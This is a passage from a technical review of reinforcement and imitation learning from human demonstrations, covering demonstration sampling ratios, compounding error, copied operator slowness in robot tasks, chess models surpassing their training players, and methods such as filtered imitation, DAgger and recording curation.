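The same calculation makes RLPD's 50% share look less extreme. Each attempt at the pen task lasts 100 steps, so the full dataset of 500 trajectories has about 50,000 transitions, and the 22 human trajectories have about 2,200.

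| Set-up (estimates) | Share | Draws per stored item, relative to one of the learner's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2D3, Baseball, full buffer | 1/256 | 1.7 |
| R2D3, Baseball, if the share were one half | 1/2 | 440 |
| RLPD, pen, all earlier data, after 100,000 steps | 1/2 | 2 |
| RLPD, pen, human data only, after 100,000 steps | 1/2 | 45 |

With its full dataset, RLPD weighted each stored transition about as heavily as R2D3 did, although the share of stored data in their batches differed 128-fold. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how much stored data and how much of its own experience each method had. The human-only test is the exception, because RLPD still learned when it sampled each human transition 45 times as often as each of its own.

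### What else could explain the gap?

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a large share may lead the network to overfit, memorising the recordings instead of learning something that works in new situations. In a million updates, R2D3 would draw each Baseball sequence about 110 times if demonstrations made up 1/256 of each batch, and about 14,000 times if they made up 1/2. But RLPD still learned when its only earlier data was the 2,200 human transitions, which it would repeat even more. Each update uses 128 earlier transitions, so it would draw each human one about 58,000 times in a million updates.

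Repetition alone therefore doesn't prevent learning, but it may do more harm in R2D3's tasks, where the network sees images and the colours and layout change with every attempt. One hundred recordings cover few of those combinations, so a network could predict a recording's reward by recognising its wallpaper.

The number and quality of the recordings can also matter more than their share. In the main experiment, R2D3 never solved Throw Across. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected a memory problem, but only 54% of the recordings for that task were successful. After they collected 30 more, every copy of R2D3 solved it. If they left ρ unchanged, demonstrations still made up the same share of each batch.

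Varied demonstrations don't always help. Schuck and colleagues found that training failed completely when the program generating their demonstrations moved the tire in several ways, such as kicking it or pushing it with the robot's shoulder. Training worked when the program used only one method, even though slightly fewer of its demonstrations succeeded. R2D3's three demonstrators may also have played in different ways. If so, a small share of demonstrations in each batch would have reduced the conflict between their approaches, but nobody has tested this.

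The length of training is a more plausible explanation than the rarity of reward for why R2D3 needed so few demonstrations. Its rewards were extremely rare, which should favour a larger share, as it did in RLPD and in tire rolling. At a share of 1/256, R2D3 draws a human sequence about once every eight batches, and roughly one in 11 of those sequences contains the end of a recording. Ignoring priorities, it therefore draws a human success about once in 90 batches. That is enough to start value spreading backwards if the learner has billions of steps to practise, but a robot that has to learn in an hour can't wait that long.

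The effect of the network's memory on the best share of demonstrations is unknown. Gulcehre and colleagues also tuned the share for a version of R2D3 without memory, but that version failed on every task, so there was no best share to compare.

Safeguards against overestimated values are a stronger candidate. Demonstrations leave out most of the actions a person could have taken, so sampling demonstrations more often means relying more on value estimates that nothing corrects. RLPD limits those estimates with layer normalisation, and without it the learner made no progress on the 22 human trajectories. Schuck and colleagues also use a share of one half, and build the highest and lowest possible values into their network. R2D3 uses double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation but sets no upper limit on the estimates.

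The grasping experiment by Chan and colleagues supports this explanation. All of their learners had the same 50 demonstrations and drew half of each training batch from them. Their method discourages the network from treating unrelated situations alike, which kept its value estimates below the highest possible return. Two alternatives without this safeguard produced impossibly high estimates, and neither ever picked up the bag. A share of one half can evidently work or fail completely depending on how the learner estimates values. We don't know whether the alternatives would have worked with a smaller share.

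### Choosing a share

Making demonstrations half of each batch is a reasonable first choice when training has to be short, rewards are rare and the learner limits its value estimates. The evidence for a much smaller share comes from one learner with 100 recordings per task and billions of steps of practice. In a similar setup, it makes sense to try shares that differ by large factors, such as 1/2, 1/16 and 1/256, since comparing only 25% with 50% could miss the best range. It also helps to calculate how often the learner draws each human transition relative to each of its own. If that ratio is in the hundreds and the value estimates exceed any reward the task can give, lowering the share is an obvious thing to try.

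Drawing a fixed half of each batch from demonstrations can also hurt once the policy is better than its demonstrators. Chan and colleagues dealt with this by adding the robot's successes to the demonstration buffer. Schuck and colleagues, who removed the demonstrations early, found that keeping them longer slowed learning on every task except reaching.

The missing experiment would use one learner and one set of human recordings, and vary the demonstration share from 1/256 to 1/2 along with the number of recordings, with and without a limit on value estimates. This would separate the explanations that are confounded in R2D3 and RLPD. The experiment should also measure how often the policy chooses the same actions as people. The sweeps above measured only success or reward, so they don't show whether a larger share makes a policy more human-like or makes it copy more of the demonstrators'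 errors.

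## Does the policy copy the demonstrator's mistakes?

A cloned policy can fail because it copies a demonstrator's mistake, or because a small mistake of its own takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went. Suppose a player in the corridor always jumps, except in one game out of five, when they carelessly walk at square 4 and fall into the pit. A clone that learns these habits exactly copies the error and also falls in one game out of five.

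Now suppose the player always jumps and never falls. The recordings cover only squares 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the clone accidentally walks at square 2, it reaches square 3, which has no example. Jumping was right on every recorded square, so the clone jumps again and lands in the pit on square 5. This is a compounding error, and the player's recordings contain no such error for the clone to copy.

Both clones may have the same success rate, so researchers need other tests to tell these failures apart. They can put the policy in a situation that the recordings cover and watch what it does. They can also add recordings by the same player, which should make accidental slips rarer, while a copied fall should still happen in one game in five. Or they can train a separate policy on each person's recordings, using the same number from each, and check whether each policy has its own demonstrator's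 faults.

Whether the policy copies mistakes also depends on the training loss. A value loss uses a recorded fall as evidence that walking at square 4 is worth 0, which makes the policy less likely to walk there. Copied errors come mainly from imitation losses and from penalties that pull a policy toward a clone. An imitation loss with enough weight can keep a policy choosing the human's action even after it has learned that another is better, as in the earlier example with two actions.

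### How small slips add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of compounding error. Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will receive the same kind of data after training as during it. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine its next inputs. Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on how far a policy trained by imitation can fall short of its demonstrator, and the bound grows with the square of the task's length.

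The square comes from a simple worst case. Suppose the clone slips with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrator's route, and after its first slip it gets every remaining step wrong. A first slip at step t of a T-step task then costs T − t + 1 errors, so the expected number of errors is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With one slip per thousand steps, a clone that always recovers at once makes an average of 0.1 errors in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. In the worst case, where the clone never recovers from its first slip, the averages are about 4.9 and 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. In many tasks, a slip does less harm than this. For example, a clone that accidentally walks at square 6 of the corridor has already passed the pit, so it still reaches the coin.

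Later work found that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid this growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a longer task need not make imitation any worse if the policy minimises the log-loss. The log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Summed over a recording, it measures how improbable the policy makes the whole recording, so a policy with a low enough total must behave like the demonstrator over complete games, not just at single steps. The result assumes that the network can learn the demonstrator's probabilities accurately.

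It is reasonable to assume that a policy can match the demonstrator's action exactly when the choice is between two buttons, but not when the action is a motor command. A network that predicts a speed of 4.01 cm per second when the person chose 4 has made only a tiny error, but it hasn't matched the action. Guarantees that count exact matches therefore don't apply to robots. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a robot's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grew by 5% a step, for example, would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps and 17,000 times as large after 200.

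The theorem holds even for an expert who never makes a mistake and a machine that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady one machine but destabilise the other, and the recordings don't show which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that matches the recordings makes small errors grow on at least one of the machines.

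In a simulation of such a system, a standard clone drifted further and further from the expert. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and in the end they did better than every learned policy. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the standard clone, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further.

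More varied recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over possible situations. A person's small variations might therefore be useful, because they show the policy how to get back on course. But the proof requires a precise kind of spread, which real human recordings may not have.

### Clones that score below the worst human game

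The Atari study of DQfD is a good test of how much copied mistakes can explain a clone's low scores, because one person supplied all the recordings for each game. A clone that copied that person perfectly, mistakes included, would have had about the same average score. The clone trained by Hester and colleagues did worse than the person in every game, and in 35 of the 42 its average was below the person's worst game. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 692, while the person never scored less than 31,781.

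The clone must have failed to copy much of what the person did well, because copying the person's mistakes can't explain a gap like this. Compounding error is a likely cause, since a few minutes of play cover only a small part of a game and the clone never practises recovering from bad situations. However, the scores alone don't show how much of the gap it caused, because in most games the clone couldn't reproduce all of the person's actions even on the recordings from its training.

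Hester and colleagues suggest that the player may have used information that the network didn't have. The network received only the last four frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, while a person can remember what happened a minute ago. If the network receives the same input at two moments when the player acted differently, the clone can't always match the player in both.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats a policy's inability to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior as a separate source of error, which more recordings or computing power can't remove. For example, a human driver can read a traffic officer's hand signals that a car's sensors miss. A person can feel a peg touch the edge of a hole, while a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring the peg to the right place and still fail to insert it. Such a policy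 can't avoid some mistakes, and it can learn which ones do serious harm only by acting, because training on recordings alone treats harmless and fatal mismatches the same way.

### Failed recordings and a value loss

R2D3 learned from recordings that included many failures. For Baseball, Gulcehre and colleagues report an average human score of 7.8 with a standard deviation of 4.1, almost exactly what we would expect if the apple was worth 10 points and people reached it in 78% of attempts. Three of the five R2D3 copies went on to get the apple in almost every episode, without repeating the people's 22% failure rate, and became more efficient than the people.

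R2D3 solved Throw Across only after the researchers added 30 recordings to a set of 100, of which 54 were successful. A shortage of useful examples is a more likely explanation for the earlier failure than copied mistakes, because R2D3's value loss doesn't reward it for repeating a failed attempt. If all 30 new recordings were successful, the number of successes rose by more than half, from 54 to 84, while their share rose only from 54% to 65%. Training on the original 54 successes alone would show whether the failed recordings did any harm.

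### Slow operators and slow robots

The clearest evidence of copying comes from comparing skilled and unskilled people on the same tasks. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from robomimic, a public collection in which people steer a simulated robot arm remotely. Robomimic labels two of its six operators "Better" (experienced), two "Okay" and two "Worse" (inexperienced). The study used 50 recordings per task from each Better and Worse operator. The arm puts a square nut on a rod in the Square task and moves a can from one bin to another in the Can task.

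The researchers trained policies by behaviour cloning, with no reward, on sets of 10 to 100 recordings. The main experiment had 768 policies for Square and 216 for Can. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds, and the researchers noted when each attempt first succeeded, which let them score the same attempts at any time limit. Their measure, the data multiple, is the number of Worse recordings needed to match the success rate from a given number of Better recordings, divided by the number of Better recordings.

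| Time limit | Square | Can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On Square, it took about 62 Worse recordings to match 40 Better ones at robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, but only 44 or 45 at 100 seconds. Most of the gap on this task therefore came from slowness rather than inability. With 100 recordings, policies trained on the Worse operators' data succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. For the Better operators, the rate rose only from 55% to 57%.

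Policies trained on recordings from slower operators were also slower. Among attempts that needed only one grasp, policies trained on Worse recordings took 1.95 times as long to get from grasping the nut to placing it as those trained on Better ones. For the operators, the ratio was 1.74. A diffusion policy had a higher success rate but was also slower when trained on Worse recordings. With 100 Worse recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time within 25 seconds and 75% within 100 seconds, compared with 75% and 76% for Better recordings.

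Because they copied the operators' slowness, the policies trained on Worse recordings completed 26% fewer tasks per unit of working time, even with a 100-second limit. The Worse recordings also took nearly twice as long to make as the Better ones. At the 25-second limit, Guo and colleagues calculate that switching to the Worse operators would save money only if their hourly pay was less than a third of the Better operators'.

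On Can, giving the robot more time helped much less. Even with 100 seconds, it needed 61% more Worse recordings than Better ones, so slowness explains only a small part of the difference. The study doesn't establish how much of the rest comes from copied errors and how much from compounding ones.

Regrasping, where the robot has to take hold of the object again, gives some idea of the balance on Square.

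| Square, 100 recordings | Better operators | Worse operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings with a regrasp | 2% | 19% |
| Policy attempts with a regrasp | 9% | 27% |
| Time spent in pauses, recordings | about 3.5% | 8% |
| Time spent in pauses, policies | 8% | 22% |

Both groups of policies regrasped 7 or 8 percentage points more often than the operators they learned from. This suggests that the two groups added a similar number of fumbles of their own, and that most of the gap between them came from differences between their operators. This estimate is rough because the policy figures include failed attempts, which lasted the full 100 seconds and gave the robot more time to fumble.

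The effect of adding data supports this reading. When the researchers increased the number of recordings from 24 to 100, regrasping fell from 12% to 9% for policies trained on Better recordings, but rose slightly from 25% to 27% for those trained on Worse ones.

### Why a copied pause can outlast the original

Policies trained on Worse recordings paused for 22% of the time, nearly three times as much as the operators had. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes similar behaviour in policies trained on expert recordings. The robots often stopped for long periods, particularly at delicate points where the experts had also paused or moved very little.

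Suppose an operator always holds the nut still above the rod for 20 steps before lowering it. Of the 21 recorded actions at that position, 20 are "stay" and one is "lower". A clone that picks actions at these frequencies waits 20 steps on average, like the operator. But a clone that always picks the most common action never moves, because staying leaves it in the same position. The operator knew when to stop waiting, but the recorded position doesn't contain that information.

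A network with memory could learn to wait and then move. The networks in the Square experiment had memory, but it reset every 10 steps, or half a second, and the researchers kept random variation in the actions low during testing. Both choices could have lengthened the pauses. Failed attempts may also account for some of the extra pausing, since a stuck robot stays stuck until time runs out.

On the Can task, much of the pausing came from having too little data. Policies trained on 26 recordings from Better operators paused 9% of the time, although those operators had hardly paused at all. With 100 recordings, the policies paused 1% of the time. Worse operators had paused about 5% of the time, and the same increase in recordings cut their policies' pausing from 18% to 8%. The extra recordings removed most of the pausing that the policies had added but left the pauses that the operators had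 made.

But pauses account for little of the operators' slowness. Worse recordings of Square were 1.93 times as long as Better ones on average, and the ratio was still 1.81 after Guo and colleagues removed every step in which the hand was nearly still.

### Mixing good and bad recordings

Guo and colleagues' results for mixed sets suggest that giving bad recordings less weight may not fully make up for their lower value. On Square at 25 seconds, a Worse recording is worth 1/1.55, or about 0.65, of a Better one. In a set with equal numbers of each, a recording should then be worth 0.82 of a Better one on average, so the set should need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many recordings as an all-Better set. It actually needed about 1.37 times as many, 13% more than predicted (95% interval 6% to 21%).

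This excess stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, whereas the gap between the two groups shrank when the robot had more time. On Can, the excess was 9%, with an interval of 1% to 17%.

Recording length seemed a likely cause, since robomimic's usual method draws more training sequences from longer recordings. The Worse operators made half of the recordings in a mixed set but supplied 66% of the training sequences. Allowing for this in the prediction cut the excess from 13% to 6% at 25 seconds and from 13% to 11% at 100 seconds.

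The excess remained when the researchers gave every recording equal weight. They trained another 576 policies, half with the usual method and half with equal weights. Equal weighting lowered the Worse operators' share of the sequences to 50%, but the excess was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual method. Given the uncertainty, equal weighting could have raised or lowered the number of recordings needed by up to 12%, so a modest benefit is still possible.

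A second result is harder to explain by weighting. With 100 recordings and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for all-Worse policies and 57% for all-Better ones. Replacing half of the Worse recordings with Better ones therefore lowered the success rate by five percentage points, with an interval of one to nine, though this drop didn't appear with 24 recordings. If the mixed set's value were a weighted average of the two groups' separate values, it would do at least as well as an all-Worse set of the same size, whatever the weights.

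The most likely explanation is that people who work differently give the network conflicting training examples. If one operator moves quickly at some point and another moves slowly, the network gets two different commands for the same situation. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, which they credit to Shi and colleagues, but they didn't test it directly.

Recordings from skilled operators also conflicted. With 40 recordings of Square in each case, policies trained on a single Better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both Better operators. Combining one Better and one Worse operator had mixed effects. Pairs that included the weaker of the two Worse operators needed about 30% more recordings than predicted, partly because that person's recordings were worth less than the group average. One pair with the stronger Worse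 operator needed about 15% fewer than predicted.

Reweighting can reduce a bad operator's influence, but it gives the network no information about which behavior to use in which situation. Lowering the demonstration share ρ is even less selective, because it reduces the weight of good and bad recordings together. Discarding the Worse recordings would remove the conflict, but also any useful information they contain. Adding 40 Worse recordings to 40 Better ones improved the policy about as much as adding 18 more Better ones would have. Guo and colleagues didn't test weights between zero and equal treatment, so an intermediate weight might work better than either.

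These policies were trained without a reward that penalised slowness. In the earlier robot experiments that combined demonstrations with reward, the trained policies usually finished faster than their human demonstrators. The mixing results therefore apply most directly to behaviour cloning and to the imitation part of a combined loss.

### When a clone outplays its teachers

A clone can sometimes do better than all of its demonstrators without training on any reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to predict the next move in games between people on the website Lichess, training each one only on games by players up to a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they almost always chose their most probable continuation. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

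A model that reproduces its training data exactly can't do this. If it learns from k players equally, the probability it gives to each move is the average of theirs:

f̄(move) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(move)

If a model follows the probabilities it learned from the players, its expected result in a given position is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. To do better than the best player, the model has to change those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the learned probabilities. Near 0, it almost always takes the top choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

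Voting removes mistakes that players don't share. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six bad moves. Each bad move gets only 10% of the votes, so the best move wins. If in another position 45% find the best move and 55% choose the same bad move, the bad move wins.

| Position | Players who find the best move | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
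| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Shared mistake | 45% | 45% | 0% |

Voting turns a shared mistake that people make 55% of the time into one that the model makes every time. Whether a low temperature helps overall depends on how many positions there are of each type and how serious each mistake is.

In chess between weak players, most mistakes seem to be scattered. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the share of its moves that the chess engine Stockfish ranked first from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, rose by only about two percentage points. The improvement was much larger in a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

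The researchers think that the 1500 model failed to surpass its teachers because their mistakes were less varied. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Move choices were less varied in the sets that included stronger players, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly in openings and endgames. They also stress that the effect removes errors and provides no evidence that a model can find ideas its teachers couldn't.

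The same reasoning applies to a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues proved that if one expert knows the best action but sometimes picks an action at random, a clone sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the expert. The careless player in the corridor walked at square 4 in one game out of five, so a clone that always takes the more common action there would jump every time and never fall.

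Both Worse operators were slow at the Square task, so a policy that learns from both is still slow. Policies that learned from just one Worse operator typically took 18.5 or 18.8 seconds to succeed, depending on the operator, compared with 7.6 and 11.2 seconds for the two Better operators.

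## How can training keep the guidance and drop the mistakes?

Behaviour cloning does not distinguish a person's good actions from bad ones, so the network learns a careless step into the corridor's pit in the same way as a jump over it. To separate the two, a designer has to add information, such as the reward, the policy's own later successes, further help from the demonstrator or a measure of each recording's quality. Alternatively, the designer can have the network imitate everything at first and stop imitating later in training.

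### Imitating only the better actions

The people who recorded the block-stacking demonstrations for *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* occasionally dropped a block. To keep the policy from learning such slips, the researchers used the value estimates to filter the imitation loss:

L_BC = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² · 1[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))]

The last factor is 1 if the person's action a_i has a higher estimated value than the policy's own action π(s_i), and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore imitates the person only where the person's action seems better.

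With accurate estimates, the filtered loss removes the compromise that an ordinary imitation loss produces. In the earlier gripper example, the best speed was 10 cm per second, the operator chose 4, and the policy settled in between. The penalty grew with the squared distance from 10, so every speed between 4 and 16 is better than the operator's. If the policy is slower than 4, the filtered loss pulls it up to 4 and then stops applying, and the reward raises the speed from there to 10.

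Across five runs of each version, the filter helped the learner stack three blocks sooner. Results on taller towers were mixed, with only one or two runs each. The researchers suggest that flaws in the demonstrations mattered less on these towers because the learner also got a reward for each block in place.

The filter relies on the same estimates that steer the policy, so it can't catch their errors. Suppose the learner has seen few fast movements and wrongly estimates that the gripper's best speed is 20. Every speed between 4 and 36 then looks better than the operator's, so imitation switches off and the policy settles at 20. That speed loses nearly three times as much reward as the operator's does. An unfiltered imitation loss with λ equal to k would have kept the policy at 12, close to the true optimum. In the corridor, before the learner has practised, the network's false value of 2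 for walking at square 4 would switch off imitation on the square where it matters most.

In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) traced the failures of a related method, Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL), to this problem. IBRL trains a separate clone. At every step, it compares the clone's action with the learned policy's and takes the one with the higher estimated value. It chooses the same way when computing targets for the value loss. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the value network has no data on the clone's actions, so IBRL can choose an overestimated action from the learned policy. That action takes the robot further from the demonstrations, where the clone's suggestions get worse too.

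Shen and Sloth compare averages instead. Their learner follows the clone μ when

mean Q(s_D, μ(s_D)) > mean Q(s_B, π(s_B))

where the situations s_D come from the demonstrations and s_B from the replay buffer. The estimates for the clone are then more reliable, because they cover only situations that the demonstrations contain. On a simulated drawer-opening task with rare rewards, changing this rule alone raised the average reward from 683 to 2,475. On a bucket-loading task, where IBRL already did nearly as well as possible, the reward rose only from 71.7 to 76.5. Both comparisons used two training runs per method.

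An average can't identify one bad step in an otherwise good recording, because it is used to choose between the whole clone and the whole learned policy. It also doesn't measure how the clone performs away from the demonstrations. Shen and Sloth warn that the learner may therefore keep following a clone that can't recover from a deviation.

They also tested poor demonstrations on the drawer task, where a trained program had produced the recordings. In one set, half of the data came from a policy that acted at random. In the other, they added noise to the program's actions. A plain clone failed on the half-random set, while a policy trained with both a cloning loss and value estimates learned well from it. When that policy replaced the clone, the full method reached about the same reward on both sets.

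Random actions are easy to filter out because they rarely lead to a reward. The slow operators in Guo and colleagues' study did get the nut onto the rod, so value estimates can distinguish their recordings from faster ones only if later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.98 per step, a success that comes 50 steps later is worth 36% as much. Without a discount, the filter would treat a slow recording as a good one.

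### Grading the weight by advantage

The filter either applies the imitation loss in full or drops it. Advantage weighting is the graded version. The advantage of an action, A = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much its estimated value exceeds a baseline for the situation. RAPolicy, the robot method in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, multiplies the imitation loss on each recorded action by

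w = exp(clip(A/β, −c, c))

with β = 0.5 and c = 3. The clip keeps the exponent between −3 and 3, so the weight runs from 0.05 to 20, and an action exactly at the baseline gets a weight of 1. A success earns 10 points. Ignoring discounting, an action that raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points above the baseline therefore gets the maximum weight.

Apart from the clip, this leads to the same policy as a KL penalty toward a clone. If τ(a) is how often an action occurs in the recordings, the weighted loss

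−Σ_a τ(a) · exp(A(a)/β) · log π(a)

is lowest when π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/β), since V(s) is the same for every action in a situation and cancels. This is the earlier formula with β in place of λ. A smaller β drops more of the mistake, but also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

Weighting can only favor some recorded actions over others. If every recording of a situation contains the same mistake, a low weight makes the network fit the mistake less closely but doesn't provide a better action. RAPolicy gets alternative actions by adding random noise to the robot's actions and storing the results, together with corrections from a person.

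On a charger-plugging task, success depended heavily on how the network learned its values. RAPolicy normally computes its targets only from recorded actions, and it reached 100% success within 30 minutes of training. A version whose targets used the current policy's predicted next action reached only 10% after 40 minutes. Each round of updates took over three times as long in that version, so it had completed fewer rounds by then, but its success rate was still only about 40% after two hours.

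### Lowering the weight or removing the data

A designer can also lower the weight on imitation over time, without judging individual actions. In the earlier example with two actions worth 1.0 and 1.5, the margin loss made the policy choose the human's action, the worse of the two, whenever the loss's weight e was more than half of v, the weight on the value errors. Once a schedule lowers e below half of v, the policy switches to the better action. But the schedule lowers the weight on every demonstration at the same rate, including those the policy still needs.

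Electronic Arts removed demonstrations abruptly when it trained a goalkeeper for the video game EA SPORTS FC 25. The demonstrations came from the game's built-in goalkeeper program, as *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* describes. Training went through phases of increasing difficulty. At the start of each phase, half of every batch came from the built-in program and half from the learner's own play. Every 100,000 steps, the researchers completely reinitialised the networks and retrained them on stored data. After the first reset in each phase, they dropped the built-in program's data. From then on, the program could influence the new networks only through the situations it had helped the learner reach.

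An experienced player then played 400 short games against the two goalkeepers, without knowing which one was in goal. The trained goalkeeper saved 54.1% of shots and the built-in one saved 48.3%. Chance alone could produce such a gap at least about one time in ten with this many games. An automated test of 2,000 shots provides stronger evidence. The trained goalkeeper saved an average of 73.5% over five training runs, compared with 65.6% for the built-in one.

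The learner evidently wasn't limited to its demonstrator's level, but the experiment doesn't show that removing the demonstration data was the reason, because the researchers didn't train a version that kept it. A version that never had the data learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level, so the demonstrations mainly saved time. The training data also didn't include any human play. Testers found the new goalkeeper more realistic, but its behaviour came from a reward and practice scenarios that a professional goalkeeper helped to design.

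Removing demonstrations from training works only if the policy can already do without them. Schuck and colleagues removed them once their robot succeeded 10% of the time, so the timing depended on the policy's progress rather than on a fixed number of steps.

### Replacing the recordings with better ones

RAPolicy keeps drawing half of each batch from its demonstration buffer, which holds human corrections and the robot's 20 fastest successes. When the robot completes the task faster than the slowest of those 20, the new run replaces it. The policy therefore imitates as much as before while the examples improve. This should reduce the slowness that policies copy from their operators.

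For each of four real-robot tasks, the researchers trained a policy on 10 demonstrations, then left those demonstrations out of the buffer. These initial policies succeeded in 0% to 15% of attempts. After one to two hours of further training, they succeeded in 100% of attempts at plugging in a charger, 95% at putting a banana in a basket, 80% at wiping a whiteboard and 70% at stacking blocks, with 20 attempts per task. The researchers didn't compare this buffer with a fixed one, so we don't know how much of the gain came from replacing the runs.

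Choosing the fastest runs can favour risky actions that happened to work. Suppose a quick grasp works half the time and a careful one 90% of the time, and the robot tries each 50 times. It records about 25 quick successes and 45 careful ones, and the 20 fastest are probably all quick. A policy that cloned those runs would learn the riskier grasp. RAPolicy reduces this bias by also training its value estimates on the failures. If training samples the quick grasp equally from the two buffers, its estimated success rate is 75%, which is too high but still below the careful grasp's 90%.

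Human corrections stay in the buffer no matter how good the robot gets. Only the advantage weight reduces the influence of a bad correction.

### Correcting the policy where it goes wrong

Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects demonstrations in the situations that the policy reaches. The policy acts, and an expert states what they would have done at each step. The designer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the corridor, a clone of the player who always jumps might slip and land on square 3, where the recordings it learned from have no example. The expert's answer there is to walk, which takes the clone to square 4, where it can jump safely.

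This addresses compounding error by teaching the policy to recover from its own mistakes. It doesn't remove errors copied from the expert, because the training target is still the expert's action. An expert who always pauses before lowering a nut would recommend the same pause in whatever state the policy reached.

DAgger also needs an expert throughout training, which *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* gives as a reason to prefer a fixed set of recordings. Later versions require less from the expert. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, and the policy imitates those corrections without using a reward. In the RAPolicy paper's comparison on five tasks, starting from a policy that succeeded 52% of the time, HG-DAgger raised the success rate to 70% and RAPolicy raised it to 88%, with 50 attempts each. RAPolicy also needed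 fewer interventions. Using a reward probably contributed to RAPolicy's advantage, though the methods also differ in other ways.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted the idea to language models that fix software bugs, using stronger models instead of people as the demonstrators. A student model starts on a bug, and at a randomly chosen turn the expert model takes over and finishes. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed all the tests. They also removed runs in which a model repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. They then trained the student only on the expert's part of each run, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes without learning to make them.

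| Training of the larger student model | Bugs fixed, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
| With corrections, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| With corrections, but also imitating the student's part | 31.8% |

Training on corrections beat training on a similar number of complete expert runs by 20 bugs, though the gap could still be partly due to chance. A run can succeed and still contain steps that aren't worth copying. Repetitive runs made up less than 4% of the corrections, and all of them had passed the tests, but the last two rows show that keeping them erased almost all of the gain over plain imitation.

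### Choosing which recordings to keep

People often discard poor recordings by hand. The block-stacking demonstrators threw out more than half of theirs because they had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block. Automatic selection is harder, because how good a recording looks is not a reliable guide to whether it helps or harms training.

One common score measures how smooth the movements are, and another flags recordings that differ statistically from the rest. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that make imitation policies worse. In the corridor, a player who walks five times in a row has a perfectly regular recording but ends up in the pit, while the player who breaks the pattern by jumping at square 4 reaches the coin. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that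 choosing recordings by such intuitive measures sometimes led to worse policies than choosing at random.

*CUPID* (2025) instead estimates how each recording affects the trained policy's success. It trains a policy by behaviour cloning, runs it, and then uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing a training example's weight without retraining. In the standard form, a small increase in the weight of recording i changes the expected reward J at the rate

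−∇Jᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L_i

where L_i is the imitation loss on the recording and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. If the result is negative, the recording appears to hurt the policy, and the designer can remove it.

This approach measures what the designer cares about, but it needs test runs with a policy good enough to give a useful signal. The approximation also covers only small changes to the dataset, and removing half of the data is a large one. A recording's value can change as others are removed because, as Guo and colleagues' mixed-operator results show, a recording that helps on its own can conflict with someone else's.

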